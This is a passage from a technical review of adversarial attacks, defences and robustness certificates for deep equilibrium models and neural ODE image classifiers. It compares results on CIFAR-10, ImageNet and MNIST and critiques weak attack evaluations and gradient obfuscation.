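can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. A small perturbation of the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one.

The value of p has to be estimated from a sample of votes, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. The DEQ must solve for a new fixed point for every noisy copy. Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, used 10,000 copies per image and a confidence of 99.9%. Certification took 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a large multiscale DEQ, which processes an image at several resolutions, and 88 seconds per ImageNet image with a smaller version.

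Because the noisy copies are similar, Gao and colleagues start each fixed-point search from the state the solver found for an earlier copy rather than from zero. The solver then needs only one to three steps instead of 30. But this makes the votes depend on one another, which would invalidate the statistics. (If the solver never moved from its starting state, every vote would repeat the first.) To correct for this, they rerun a small random sample of the copies with the full solver, estimate what share of the winning class's votes it would overturn, and discard that share. If the class has 9,000 of the 10,000 votes and up to 5% of those 9,000 might be overturned, 8,550 remain, and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.53, before the allowance for sampling error.

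Using three steps per copy reduced the time to 2.6 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy at several radii, alongside results for ResNet-110, an explicit network trained and tested in the same way.

| Network | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ, 30 steps per copy | 67% | 55% | 45% | 33% | 23% | 12% |
| DEQ, 3 steps from an earlier state | 66% | 54% | 45% | 33% | 23% | 11% |
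| ResNet-110 | 65% | 54% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 9% |

The shortcut loses almost no certified accuracy. By contrast, starting from zero and stopping after five steps lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45% to 32%. On ImageNet, with σ = 1, the full solver and the three-step shortcut both certified 33% of images at radius 1, but the shortcut took 27 seconds instead of 88. The DEQ's certified accuracy matches ResNet-110's or exceeds it by up to four percentage points, and Gao and colleagues claim only that DEQs can catch up with explicit networks.

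More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to classify. With σ = 0.12, the large DEQ classified 86% of images correctly and certified 68% at radius 0.25. It certified none at 0.5, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies gives a radius of only about 3.2σ, or 0.38. The certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier, so the guarantee holds only if the deployed system also classifies by vote.

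### The same constraints in explicit networks

For a neural ODE, a Lipschitz bound depends on how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate. If the rate of separation is at most μ, differences grow by a factor of at most e^(μT) by the end time T. With μ = 3 and T = 1 this is already 20, so a useful certificate needs μ to be close to zero or negative. The following equation guarantees that trajectories never separate, for any matrix P:

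dz/dt = −P σ(Pᵀz + b)

Its Jacobian is −PDPᵀ, where D contains the slopes of σ, and such a matrix has no positive eigenvalues. The exact solution therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A solver that adapts its steps to the input complicates the matter, because a certificate must then allow for every sequence of steps it might take. Fixing the steps avoids this and turns the neural ODE into an explicit residual network:

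z ← z − (2/‖P‖²) P σ(Pᵀz + b)

This step, called a convex potential layer, also never increases the distance between two inputs. A refinement called the SLL layer scales each column of P separately and is among the stronger explicit designs with a built-in bound.

*Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) proves that such explicit networks are special cases of the bounded equilibrium network of Revay and colleagues, with the same Lipschitz bound. As in the general implicit model, stacking all the layers into one long state makes W triangular. The best bounded equilibrium network must therefore be at least as good as the best explicit network of this kind. Training does not necessarily find that best network, as the paper's CIFAR-10 results show. All networks in the table have a Lipschitz bound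 of 1, and the radii are perturbation lengths.

| Network | Accuracy, no perturbation | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit SLL network | 65.4% | 55.5% | 36.3% | 10.6% |
| Equilibrium network from random weights | 45.1% | 36.1% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Equilibrium network started from the SLL network | 65.5% | 56.2% | 38.0% | 12.3% |

The equilibrium network was about 19 percentage points behind the explicit one at the smallest radius when it was trained from random weights. It was 0.7 to 1.7 points ahead when it started from the trained explicit network and was trained for another 40 passes over the data. On CIFAR-100, the gain was at most 0.4 points. Havens and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the extra freedom of the equilibrium form, but they do not report results for the explicit network after 40 more passes.

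Most of the robustness in these experiments comes from the constraint. Equilibrium networks without one have the same implicit form but do far worse. Havens and colleagues estimated from a graph by Pabbaraju and colleagues that an unconstrained DEQ had a certified accuracy of roughly 10% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of only 0.01. Explicit networks with the constraint do as well as implicit ones, or nearly as well.

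The choice of certificate can matter more than the choice between implicit and explicit layers. At a radius of 108/255, Gao and colleagues report 52% certified accuracy for their smoothed DEQ, against 36% for the SLL network. (Their figures in this comparison are slightly higher than in their main results. The same DEQ has 56% at 0.28 here, but 54% at 0.25 there.) The smoothed DEQ needs 10,000 noisy copies of each input, and its guarantee is statistical. An explicit network with a known Lipschitz constant gets a certificate that holds with certainty from a single forward pass, which Brau and colleagues describe as the least computation currently known. A bounded equilibrium network uses the same formula, but it must first run a solver and then allow for the solver's remaining error.

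Explicit networks also scale more easily. Havens and colleagues used small networks, with four convolutional layers of eight channels and two dense layers, and acknowledge that the largest explicit Lipschitz networks have higher certified accuracy. They could not move on to Tiny ImageNet because rewriting a convolutional network as an equilibrium network turns its 3 × 3 filters into filters as large as the whole image.

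## Attack experiments on deep equilibrium models

Except for those obtained by randomised smoothing, robustness certificates so far cover only small or specially built DEQs. Most evidence about the robustness of ordinary DEQs comes from attack experiments, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust.

### How attacks and adversarial training work

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one step:

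x ← Π(x + α sign(∂ℓ/∂x))

The sign function makes each step change every pixel by the same amount α, and Π keeps the perturbation within the limit. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. In most of the experiments below, the limit is 8/255 per pixel.

The Square attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the other classes. AutoAttack combines Square with three gradient-based attacks, listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and the third searches for a small change that moves the image across the boundary between two classes. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

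Square uses less information than PGD and usually finds fewer errors. If it finds many more, the gradients that PGD followed were probably wrong or uninformative, a problem called gradient obfuscation. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many early defences relied on gradient obfuscation until stronger attacks broke them. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues therefore includes attacks adapted to the defence, several kinds of attack, and a check that the attacks have converged.

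Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. It looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(x + δ; θ), with the maximum taken over all permitted δ

For each training image, PGD searches for the perturbation δ with the highest loss, and the training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed image. This training usually reduces accuracy on clean images. A variant called TRADES also penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the perturbed image.

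### How a DEQ can mislead an attacker

If the solver has not reached a fixed point, the implicit gradient can have the wrong sign. For example, the layer f(z; x) = x − 2z has its fixed point at x/3. With x = 1, plain iteration from 0 gives 1, −1, 3 and −5. A network that stops after four passes outputs −5x, so its output falls when x rises. But the implicit formula gives a slope of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. An attacker who followed this gradient to lower the output would lower x, which would raise the output.

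Another problem is that the standard attack's backward solve uses only the final state. If the designer stops the solver early or averages several states to produce the output, the attack targets an output that the network no longer uses.

Yang and colleagues studied both problems on CIFAR-10. Their DEQ-Large has 10 million weights, about as many as the explicit network ResNet-18, and their DEQ-XL has 48 million, like the larger WRN-34-10. In the basic version, Broyden's method took 8 steps in the forward pass and 7 in the backward pass.

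An attractive fixed point did not by itself protect a normally trained DEQ-Large from attack. The network classified 92.53% of clean images correctly but 0% under standard PGD-10. Accuracy under attack was also zero at every intermediate state from the second onwards.

Adversarial training produced stranger results. The table compares DEQ-Large trained with the standard implicit gradient and with the phantom gradient, which backpropagates through a few extra passes of the layer. The PGD columns show results for the same ten-step attack using each gradient.

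| Training gradient | Forward steps | No attack | PGD, implicit gradient | PGD, unrolled gradient | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 8 | 78.24% | 79.97% | 37.07% | 5.95% |
| Implicit | 18 | 73.16% | 39.92% | 40.00% | 47.20% |
| Implicit | 30 | 81.17% | 41.51% | 37.12% | – |
| Implicit | 50 | 73.51% | 37.29% | 36.70% | – |
| Phantom | 8 | 78.03% | 48.03% | 42.67% | 45.34% |

The network in the first row was more accurate under attack than without one. Raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 1,000 changed its score only to 80.10%, because the gradients led the attack in the wrong direction. The network's solver never came close to a fixed point, and the residual was more than 75% of the size of the layer's output at every step. The Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, showed that the network had almost no robustness. Its adversarial training had used the same faulty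 gradients, so most of the perturbed images it trained on were probably harmless.

Using more solver steps fixed the network, and Square then found fewer errors than PGD, as expected. But training slowed to 5.3 images per second with 50 forward steps, compared with 35.4 with the phantom gradient and 8 steps. Stronger Jacobian regularisation did not help. Even with eight times the usual penalty, the solver failed to converge, and the model appeared to keep more than 60% accuracy under PGD.

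Even the best model in the table appears about 5 percentage points more robust when attacked with the implicit gradient than with the unrolled gradient, although its final relative error was only 4%. Running the backward solver for up to 20 steps narrowed this gap by only one point. A small residual therefore does not guarantee that a standard attack measures robustness correctly.

### Attacking the intermediate states

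In the adversarially trained networks, some intermediate states were much more robust to the standard attack than the final state. Yang and colleagues based two defences on this, neither of which needs extra memory. One stops the solver at the state that did best under PGD-10 on separate development images. The other averages all the states and classifies the average.

An early state can move less than the fixed point simply because the signal in it is also smaller. In the layer max(0, 0.5z + x), raising x from 1 to 1.1 moves the first state from 1 to 1.1 and the fixed point from 2 to 2.2, so both move by 10%. The argument for early exit is that early states should be less distorted because input injection adds the perturbation again at every pass, but this example shows that the repeated addition isn't enough to make them so.

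To test the defences, the attacker needs gradients for the intermediate states. Yang and colleagues estimate them in two ways. Their "simultaneous adjoint" runs the backward solve alongside the forward one. At each step it updates the row vector u from the gradient formula, using the current state zₙ in place of the fixed point:

uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − β(uₙJₙ + ∂ℓ/∂zₙ − uₙ)Bₙ

Jₙ is the Jacobian at zₙ, β is a step size, and Bₙ is Broyden's current guess for the inverse slope of the residual. The forward solver has already computed Bₙ. Multiplying u by ∂f/∂x gives the estimated gradient for the image. In the one-number example, Broyden's method moves the state from 0 to 1 to 2, using −1 and then −2 as its guesses for the inverse slope. If the loss is the state itself and β = 1, u also goes from 0 to 1 to 2. The values 1 and 2 are the true slopes with respect to x, since the two states are x and 2x.

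The other estimate, "unrolled intermediates", applies the phantom gradient to an intermediate state zₙ. The attacker treats zₙ as a constant, runs a few more damped passes of the layer from it, and backpropagates through those passes. The attacker can use the estimate for one state or average the estimates for all the intermediate states.

The next table gives accuracy under PGD-10. The third column is for attacks that use the unrolled gradient at the final state, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the gradient estimates.

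| Network and output | No attack | Attack on the final state | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom, 8 steps: final state | 78.03% | 42.67% | 42.67% |
| Phantom, 8 steps: early exit | 79.57% | 51.90% | 29.38% |
| Phantom, 8 steps: average | 79.67% | 49.02% | 47.12% |
| Implicit, 50 steps: final state | 73.51% | 36.70% | 36.70% |
| Implicit, 50 steps: early exit | 86.98% | 73.93% | 12.44% |
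| Implicit, 50 steps: average | 75.12% | 39.18% | 39.18% |

Early exit was worse than no defence. When an attack targeted the intermediate states, the 50-step network's accuracy fell to 12.44%. Early exit had seemed to double this network's robustness under the standard attack, mostly because that attack did not target those states.

Averaging held up better and gained 4.5 percentage points for the 8-step network. That gain is less certain because both attacks on averaging rely on approximate gradients. With only eight solver steps, an attacker could store every state and backpropagate through the whole calculation, including Broyden's corrections. This would give the exact gradient of the averaged output, which would test the gain more reliably than any estimate.

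### Solving and attacking at the same time

Gurumurthy and colleagues had earlier combined the attack with both solves. Each PGD step on a DEQ normally needs a complete forward solve and a complete backward solve. Their method updates all three unknowns together:

z ← f(z; x + δ)

u ← uJ + ∂ℓ/∂z

δ ← Π(δ + α u ∂f/∂x)

If z, u and δ all converge, z is the fixed point for the perturbed image, u is the correct vector for its gradient, and δ is a stationary point of the attack. On MNIST, 80 joint iterations took 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 4.4 seconds for 20 steps of PGD. The perturbations in the table have length at most 1.

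| Data and training | No attack | PGD | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 99.45% | 80.1% | 65.88% |
| MNIST, adversarial with PGD | 99.18% | 96.53% | 95.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial with joint attack | 99.32% | 95.74% | 96.63% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 78.47% | 2.38% | 3.71% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with PGD | 54.91% | 37.4% | 36.17% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with joint attack | 55.54% | 37.31% | 37.77% |

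The joint attack is designed for DEQs, and on the normally trained MNIST network it found many errors that PGD missed. But it uses the implicit gradient, so it depends on convergence as much as PGD does. It also has more trouble converging, typically taking 50 to 100 iterations, compared with 10 to 20 for an ordinary DEQ. Each adversarially trained network did slightly better against the attack used in its training, which suggests that neither attack finds the worst case. Gurumurthy and colleagues report no Square or AutoAttack results. The experiments are convincing evidence that ordinary DEQs are vulnerable, but much weaker evidence for the 37% that adversarial training appears to achieve.

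### Are DEQs as robust as explicit networks?

Yang and colleagues compared averaging, their best defence, with published results for adversarially trained explicit networks of the same size. The last column gives the lower of the two attack scores.

| Network | No attack | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% | 47.12% |
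| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 52.19% |
| DEQ-XL | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% | 51.70% |

They describe the DEQs as competitive with the explicit networks or even slightly more robust, but only DEQ-XL is more robust, and only under AutoAttack. An attacker can choose the stronger attack, so robustness should be judged by each model's lower score, and by that measure the DEQs are behind by 1.4 and 0.5 percentage points. They are also less accurate on clean images, by 2.9 and 4.9 points.

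The DEQs were tested against both attack methods with several gradient estimates each, while the explicit networks were tested against only the standard versions. This did not necessarily make the test harder for the DEQs, because an attacker can compute an explicit network's gradients exactly and doesn't need a range of estimates.

AutoAttack's results suggest that the gradient estimates were poor. AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, so it should find more errors than PGD-10. It did on both explicit networks, but it found fewer on both DEQs. Yang and colleagues suggest that it overfits to the estimated gradients, which may be inaccurate or belong to states other than those the defence relies on. If so, the 54.09% for DEQ-XL reflects the failure of the attack as much as the strength of the network.

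The scoring also favours the DEQs. Yang and colleagues report accuracy under the single gradient estimate that lowers it most. Attacks using different estimates may succeed on different images, so the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all of these attacks could be lower.

Finally, the DEQs came this close to the explicit networks only with the averaging defence. When the output was taken from the final state, as is normal for a DEQ, DEQ-Large scored 37.27% under AutoAttack and DEQ-XL scored 43.97%, which are 11 and 8 points below the explicit networks. At best, the results are consistent with rough parity, and attacks with better gradients might show that DEQs are less robust.

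### Controlling the path to the fixed point

In a follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) state that the earlier DEQs still fall behind explicit networks. They change adversarial training by computing the loss at a randomly chosen intermediate state, so that training shapes the solver's whole path and not just its end. They also adjust the input at test time while the solver runs.

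The adjustment uses the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. On average, more than three quarters of the clean images had lower entropy than their attacked versions. After every second solver step, the method therefore takes ten gradient steps on the input to lower the entropy, keeping the total change within 8/255. This is meant to move a perturbed image back towards a confident, correct answer.

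Yang, Li and colleagues attack each of the 8 states, unrolling 1 to 9 passes with two damping values, for a total of 144 PGD variants. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of them. All the DEQs are the size of DEQ-Large and use early exit.

| Training | Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| PGD | DEQ | 77.89% | 49.45% | 47.58% |
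| PGD | DEQ, entropy steps | 77.51% | 51.62% | 49.31% |
| PGD | DEQ, both changes | 80.63% | 49.22% | 43.79% |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 81.47% | – | 49.14% |
| TRADES | DEQ | 74.92% | 50.46% | 50.33% |
| TRADES | DEQ, entropy steps | 73.80% | 51.41% | 50.52% |
| TRADES | DEQ, both changes | 78.89% | 55.18% | 51.50% |

The best DEQ is 2.4 percentage points more robust than ResNet-18 and 2.6 points less accurate on clean images. This is the strongest evidence so far in favor of DEQs on this benchmark, but it depends on the training method. The two changes together help with TRADES but lower the AutoAttack score by almost 4 points with ordinary adversarial training.

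AutoAttack is now stronger than PGD in every row that reports both. Yang, Li and colleagues attribute this to better gradient estimates, which they obtained by searching all combinations of state and number of passes. If they are right, the earlier comparison is less reliable, because its AutoAttack scores came from a much less thorough search. The plain DEQ with early exit scores 47.58% here but scored 25.41% in the first study, so results for early exit evidently vary a great deal with the training run or the choice of state.

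The follow-up tests its defence against adapted attacks more thoroughly than the other DEQ defence papers do. Besides the 144 variants, it transfers attacks between versions of the model and runs Square on 1,000 images. The best model kept about 67% accuracy under Square, well above the PGD score, so there is no sign of the failure seen in the first study. The remaining gap is that the attacks unroll the layer but don't backpropagate through the entropy step, in which the defence changes the input. An attacker could also look for perturbations that make the network confidently wrong, since lowering the entropy would then reinforce the error.

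### Stability as a defence

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, try to make the fixed point itself more stable. They use a Lyapunov function V, a kind of artificial height that must keep falling until the system comes to rest. If F(z) is the direction in which the state moves, the condition is

∇V(z)ᵀF(z) ≤ −αV(z)

for a constant α that sets the minimum rate of descent. Where F breaks the condition, the method subtracts just enough of ∇V to restore it. V is learned and has the form

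V(z) = s(g(z) − g(0)) + ‖z‖²

where g is a convex network and s is a convex function that never decreases, with s(0) = 0. An extra layer with orthogonal weights is meant to keep the classes apart.

The construction does not provide the property it is named for. For every image, V is zero at z = 0 and positive everywhere else. A system in which V always falls must therefore end at 0, and running it until it settles would erase all information about the image. The DEQ's fixed point z* violates the condition unless z* = 0, because F(z*) is zero by definition and the condition requires V to keep falling. Even a correct proof of stability would concern disturbances to the state, whereas an attacker changes the image.

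The experiments used only PGD and I-FGSM, a close variant without the random starting point. Both took steps of 1/255, and the number of steps rose from 2 at the smallest perturbation limit to 10 at the largest. The figures below are for PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Network | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ | 87.71% | 33.37% | 22.87% | 11.12% |
| Lyapunov-stable DEQ | 87.87% | 45.04% | 44.81% | 43.96% |
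| ResNet-56 | – | 52.70% | 45.07% | 36.58% |
| VGG-16 | – | 55.90% | 49.24% | 36.46% |

The Lyapunov-stable DEQ's accuracy barely changes as the attack gets stronger. Chu and colleagues present this as a strength, but it looks more like a failed attack. Two steps with a perturbation limit of 2/255 removed almost half of the network's accuracy, yet ten steps with a limit of 8/255 removed barely any more. Even a robust network normally loses accuracy as the permitted perturbation grows.

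Other results in the paper also suggest that the attacks were weak. The conventional explicit networks kept about 36% accuracy at 8/255, whereas a stronger attack usually brings normally trained networks close to zero. On MNIST, even the plain DEQ's accuracy barely changed between 2/255 and 8/255, from 45.98% to 45.23%, so Lyapunov functions can't explain that flatness. After TRADES training, the Lyapunov-stable DEQ scored 72.42% under I-FGSM and 48.33% under PGD at the same limit, a very large gap for two such similar attacks. The paper reports no results for Square, AutoAttack or attacks on intermediate states, so its experiments don't establish that the method works.

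*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* tests another kind of network that settles to a steady state. Its neighbouring layers influence each other in both directions through the same weights, so the whole network follows an energy function, as a DEQ with symmetric weights does. During training, the network first settles freely. It then settles twice more, once with its output nudged slightly towards the correct answer and once with its output nudged slightly away from it. The difference between the two nudged states determines how each weight changes.

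The networks had four convolutional layers and no adversarial training. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The adversarially trained network had learned to withstand perturbations of length 1.

| Network | No attack | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 3/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 67% | 38% | 15% | 7% | 12% |
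| Equilibrium propagation | 64% | 51% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| Adversarially trained | 56% | 57% | 51% | 26% | 38% |

Equilibrium propagation helped against small perturbations, but the advantage was gone at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The paper calls the robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, based on an average over all attacks and strengths. That average weights weak and strong attacks equally and obscures the 20-percentage-point gap at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the equilibrium network's AutoAttack scores are identical to its scores under a different attack that measures perturbation size differently. This is probably a copying error, so the CIFAR-100 results are safer to use.

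The checks for gradient obfuscation are better than those in the Lyapunov paper. The attacker could differentiate through the settling process, and the attack grew stronger with more settling steps, levelling off at about 70 steps. If settling had hidden the gradient, more steps should have made the attack weaker. AutoAttack also found more errors than Square. The modest gain against small perturbations therefore looks real, though it may come from the training rule or the feedback connections rather than from the steady state itself.

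### Tests since 2024

No attack study of general DEQs seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and Sato still cites the two by Yang's group. The reversible DEQ of McCallum and colleagues would be a good subject for a new study, because an attacker would not need to estimate its gradients.

Despite evidence against the idea that attractors protect a network, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) still write in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that DEQs "naturally resist adversarial perturbations". Their own network consists of coupled oscillators that pull their neighbours towards a consistent pattern. After self-supervised pretraining and without adversarial training, it kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a version of AutoAttack for networks with random components. The attack averages its gradients over 20 random starts because the oscillators start in random states.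 Without the pretraining, the network's accuracy under attack was 64.98%. A ResNet with the same pretraining had almost no accuracy under attack.

Habibi and colleagues also ran Square, transferred attacks and PGD with up to 100 steps to check for obfuscated gradients. The result provides little evidence about DEQs, because the network takes three update steps in each of three blocks and never solves for a fixed point. Oscillating dynamics also do not guarantee robustness. Raising the dimension of each oscillator from 2 to 4 improved accuracy on clean images but sharply reduced it under attack.

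## Attacks and unfamiliar conditions: neural ODEs and optimisation layers

Like DEQs, neural ODEs gained a reputation for robustness because of how their internal states behave. Two trajectories of the same differential equation never meet. Yan, Du and colleagues argued in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) that this limits how far a small perturbation can move the output.

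### Trajectories that never cross

Yan and colleagues illustrate the argument with a state that is a single number. Suppose an image gives the starting state 1, and two neighbouring trajectories start at 0.9 and 1.1. If a perturbation moves the image's starting state to 1.05, the new trajectory can't cross its neighbours, so it must end between them. The perturbation therefore can't change the output by more than the distance between the neighbours at the end time.

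That distance can still be large. If dz/dt = 3z and T = 1, the neighbours end at 18.1 and 22.1, so the layer magnifies every perturbation twentyfold even though no trajectories cross. As with certificates for neural ODEs, a guarantee requires a limit on how fast trajectories separate. The Lipschitz constant of f provides one, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this constant is very difficult to bound directly. Explicit networks also have finite Lipschitz constants, so this kind of bound is not unique to neural ODEs.

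The argument also holds only for a one-dimensional state. In two or more dimensions, a trajectory can go around its neighbours, and the states in image classifiers have thousands of dimensions.

A solver's approximate trajectories can cross. For dz/dt = −15z, an Euler step of length 0.1 multiplies the state by −0.5, so states that start at 1 and −1 swap signs in one step. Yan and colleagues used Euler's method with this step length and T = 1, so their network was an explicit residual network with ten blocks that shared weights. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves a bound for the states that Runge–Kutta solvers compute, but notes that the bound is weaker for solvers that adapt their steps.

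Yan and colleagues also proposed a "time-invariant steady" neural ODE, or TisODE. It removes t from f and penalises any movement of the state after the end time:

L = ‖∫ |f(z(t))| dt‖, taken from T to 2T

If a perturbation moves the starting state forward along its own trajectory, to where the original state would be at time T′, the perturbed output is the state that the original would reach at T + T′. The penalty keeps this output close to the original one, but it does not limit the effect of perturbations that push the starting state off its trajectory. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, give the extreme case f = 0, where the penalty is zero and no trajectories cross, but the output equals the input, so every perturbation passes through unchanged.

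### The first attack experiments

Yan and colleagues compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks that had about the same number of weights. The networks differed only in the middle, where the neural ODE had an ODE and the convolutional network had a residual block. The results below are averages over three training runs, with Gaussian noise added to some of the training images. They cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

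| Data and PGD limit per pixel | Convolutional | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 32.4% | 50.9% | 52.0% |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, 3/255 | 28.6% | 29.8% | 31.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |

The neural ODE has a clear advantage on digits but leads by only about one percentage point on the ImageNet photographs, the largest and most varied images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the differential equation, because the ODE applies its block ten times while the convolutional network applies its block only once. An explicit network that repeats a block ten times with separate weights would have been a useful third baseline.

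Later tests found smaller effects. *neural ode robustness* (hongsuh7, 2020), an informal follow-up with small networks, found that neural ODEs had a statistically significant advantage over residual networks but called it "quite small". Kang and colleagues retrained both of Yan's designs without noisy images and used a more accurate solver. On MNIST, PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.3 reduced the neural ODE's accuracy to 0.29% and TisODE's to 0.4%.

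### Robustness that came from the step size

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, first designed a more stable neural ODE and then investigated why it did so well. Their layer has two coupled states:

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

If W = 1 and we leave out σ and the damping γ, the point (x, z) moves around a circle at constant speed. Two such points stay the same distance apart, so a perturbation neither grows nor shrinks. Huang and colleagues prove stability for a small positive γ, although they set γ to zero in most of their experiments.

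SONet uses this layer throughout the network, while SOBlock uses it only in place of the first layer of a 10-layer ResNet. Neither had adversarial training. The table compares them with an adversarially trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, under attacks that can change each pixel by at most 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | ResNet with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
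| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |

Under PGD alone, SOBlock seems to beat adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. Carlini–Wagner and SPSA reverse this result. Carlini–Wagner follows gradients of the gap between class scores, which are less easily distorted than gradients of the usual loss. SPSA estimates a direction by comparing the scores at random nearby points, without using the network's gradients.

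Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of PGD to the adaptive solver. The solver they used, DOPRI5, computes each step at two levels of accuracy and divides the difference by the permitted error. If the result, err, is above 1, it repeats the step with a new length:

h_new = h × (1/err)^(1/5)

An err of 32, for example, halves the step (the software also applies a safety factor and limits how much the step can change). The step lengths therefore depend on the image and change as the attacker modifies it. In the earlier example dz/dt = −0.5z, if a small change in x makes the solver switch from two steps to four, the output jumps from 0.25x to 0.316x. The gradient on either side of the switch does not reflect this jump.

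To test this explanation, they trained networks with different solvers and attacked them with PGD.

| Network | Solver | No attack | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler, fixed step | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Neural ODE | Euler, fixed step | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
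| Neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| Neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

All the apparent robustness disappears with a fixed step. But the fixed-step networks took a single step of length 1 and so learned a different function, which weakens this evidence. Coarse steps also cannot fully explain the apparent robustness, because SOBlock still seems to keep 46% accuracy at a tolerance of 0.001, where the solver should follow the true trajectory closely. The Carlini–Wagner and SPSA results are stronger evidence, because they come from the same trained networks that had resisted PGD.

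Yan and colleagues used fixed steps, so this explanation doesn't apply to their results. But fixed steps alone don't protect a model from attacks. *Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Modelling in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) reports that attacks easily fool a fixed-step design that had matched the accuracy of a comparable ResNet.

An attacker can also target the solver's choice of steps. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) uses PGD to push the solver's error estimates in its first two steps across the thresholds that change the step length. *Defending Neural ODE with Tolerance Randomization* varies the solver's tolerance at random as a defence, and detects attacked images by majority vote. A fair test of that defence would need an attack that averages over the tolerances, as attacks on other randomised networks do.

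### Stable rest points as a defence

Kang and colleagues designed SODEF to make perturbations die out. It places a neural ODE between a feature extractor and the final layer. The ODE is trained so that the features of ordinary images lie close to stable rest points, to which nearby states return. Training penalties encourage three conditions at each feature: f is close to zero, the diagonal entries of its Jacobian are negative, and each diagonal entry is larger in magnitude than the other entries in its row combined. The last two conditions together guarantee that small disturbances decay. A fixed final layer keeps the classes as far apart as possible.

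Such a layer can pull features towards stable values without moving the boundary between classes, as a one-dimensional example shows. The equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable rest points at 1 and −1, which can stand for two classes, and an unstable one at 0. By T = 5, a feature of 0.2 has moved to within 0.001 of 1. If an attacker lowers the feature to 0.1, the output is still almost exactly 1. If the attacker lowers it to −0.1, the output is close to −1, so the layer has turned a small change in the feature into a change of class. The class depends only on the sign of the original feature, which a classifier could have used directly without the ODE.

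It also flattens the gradient. At 0.2, the slope of the output with respect to the feature is only 0.006, and at 0.5 it is 0.0004. For large T, this slope shrinks by a factor of about 55 whenever T increases by 2. Solver errors can then easily be larger than the gradient an attacker needs.

Kang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 fit this pattern. The perturbations have length at most 0.5, and the networks had no adversarial training.

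| Network | No attack | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ODE | 88.00% | 84.52% | 0.00% |
| Neural ODE, T = 10 | 87.90% | 85.67% | 1.33% |
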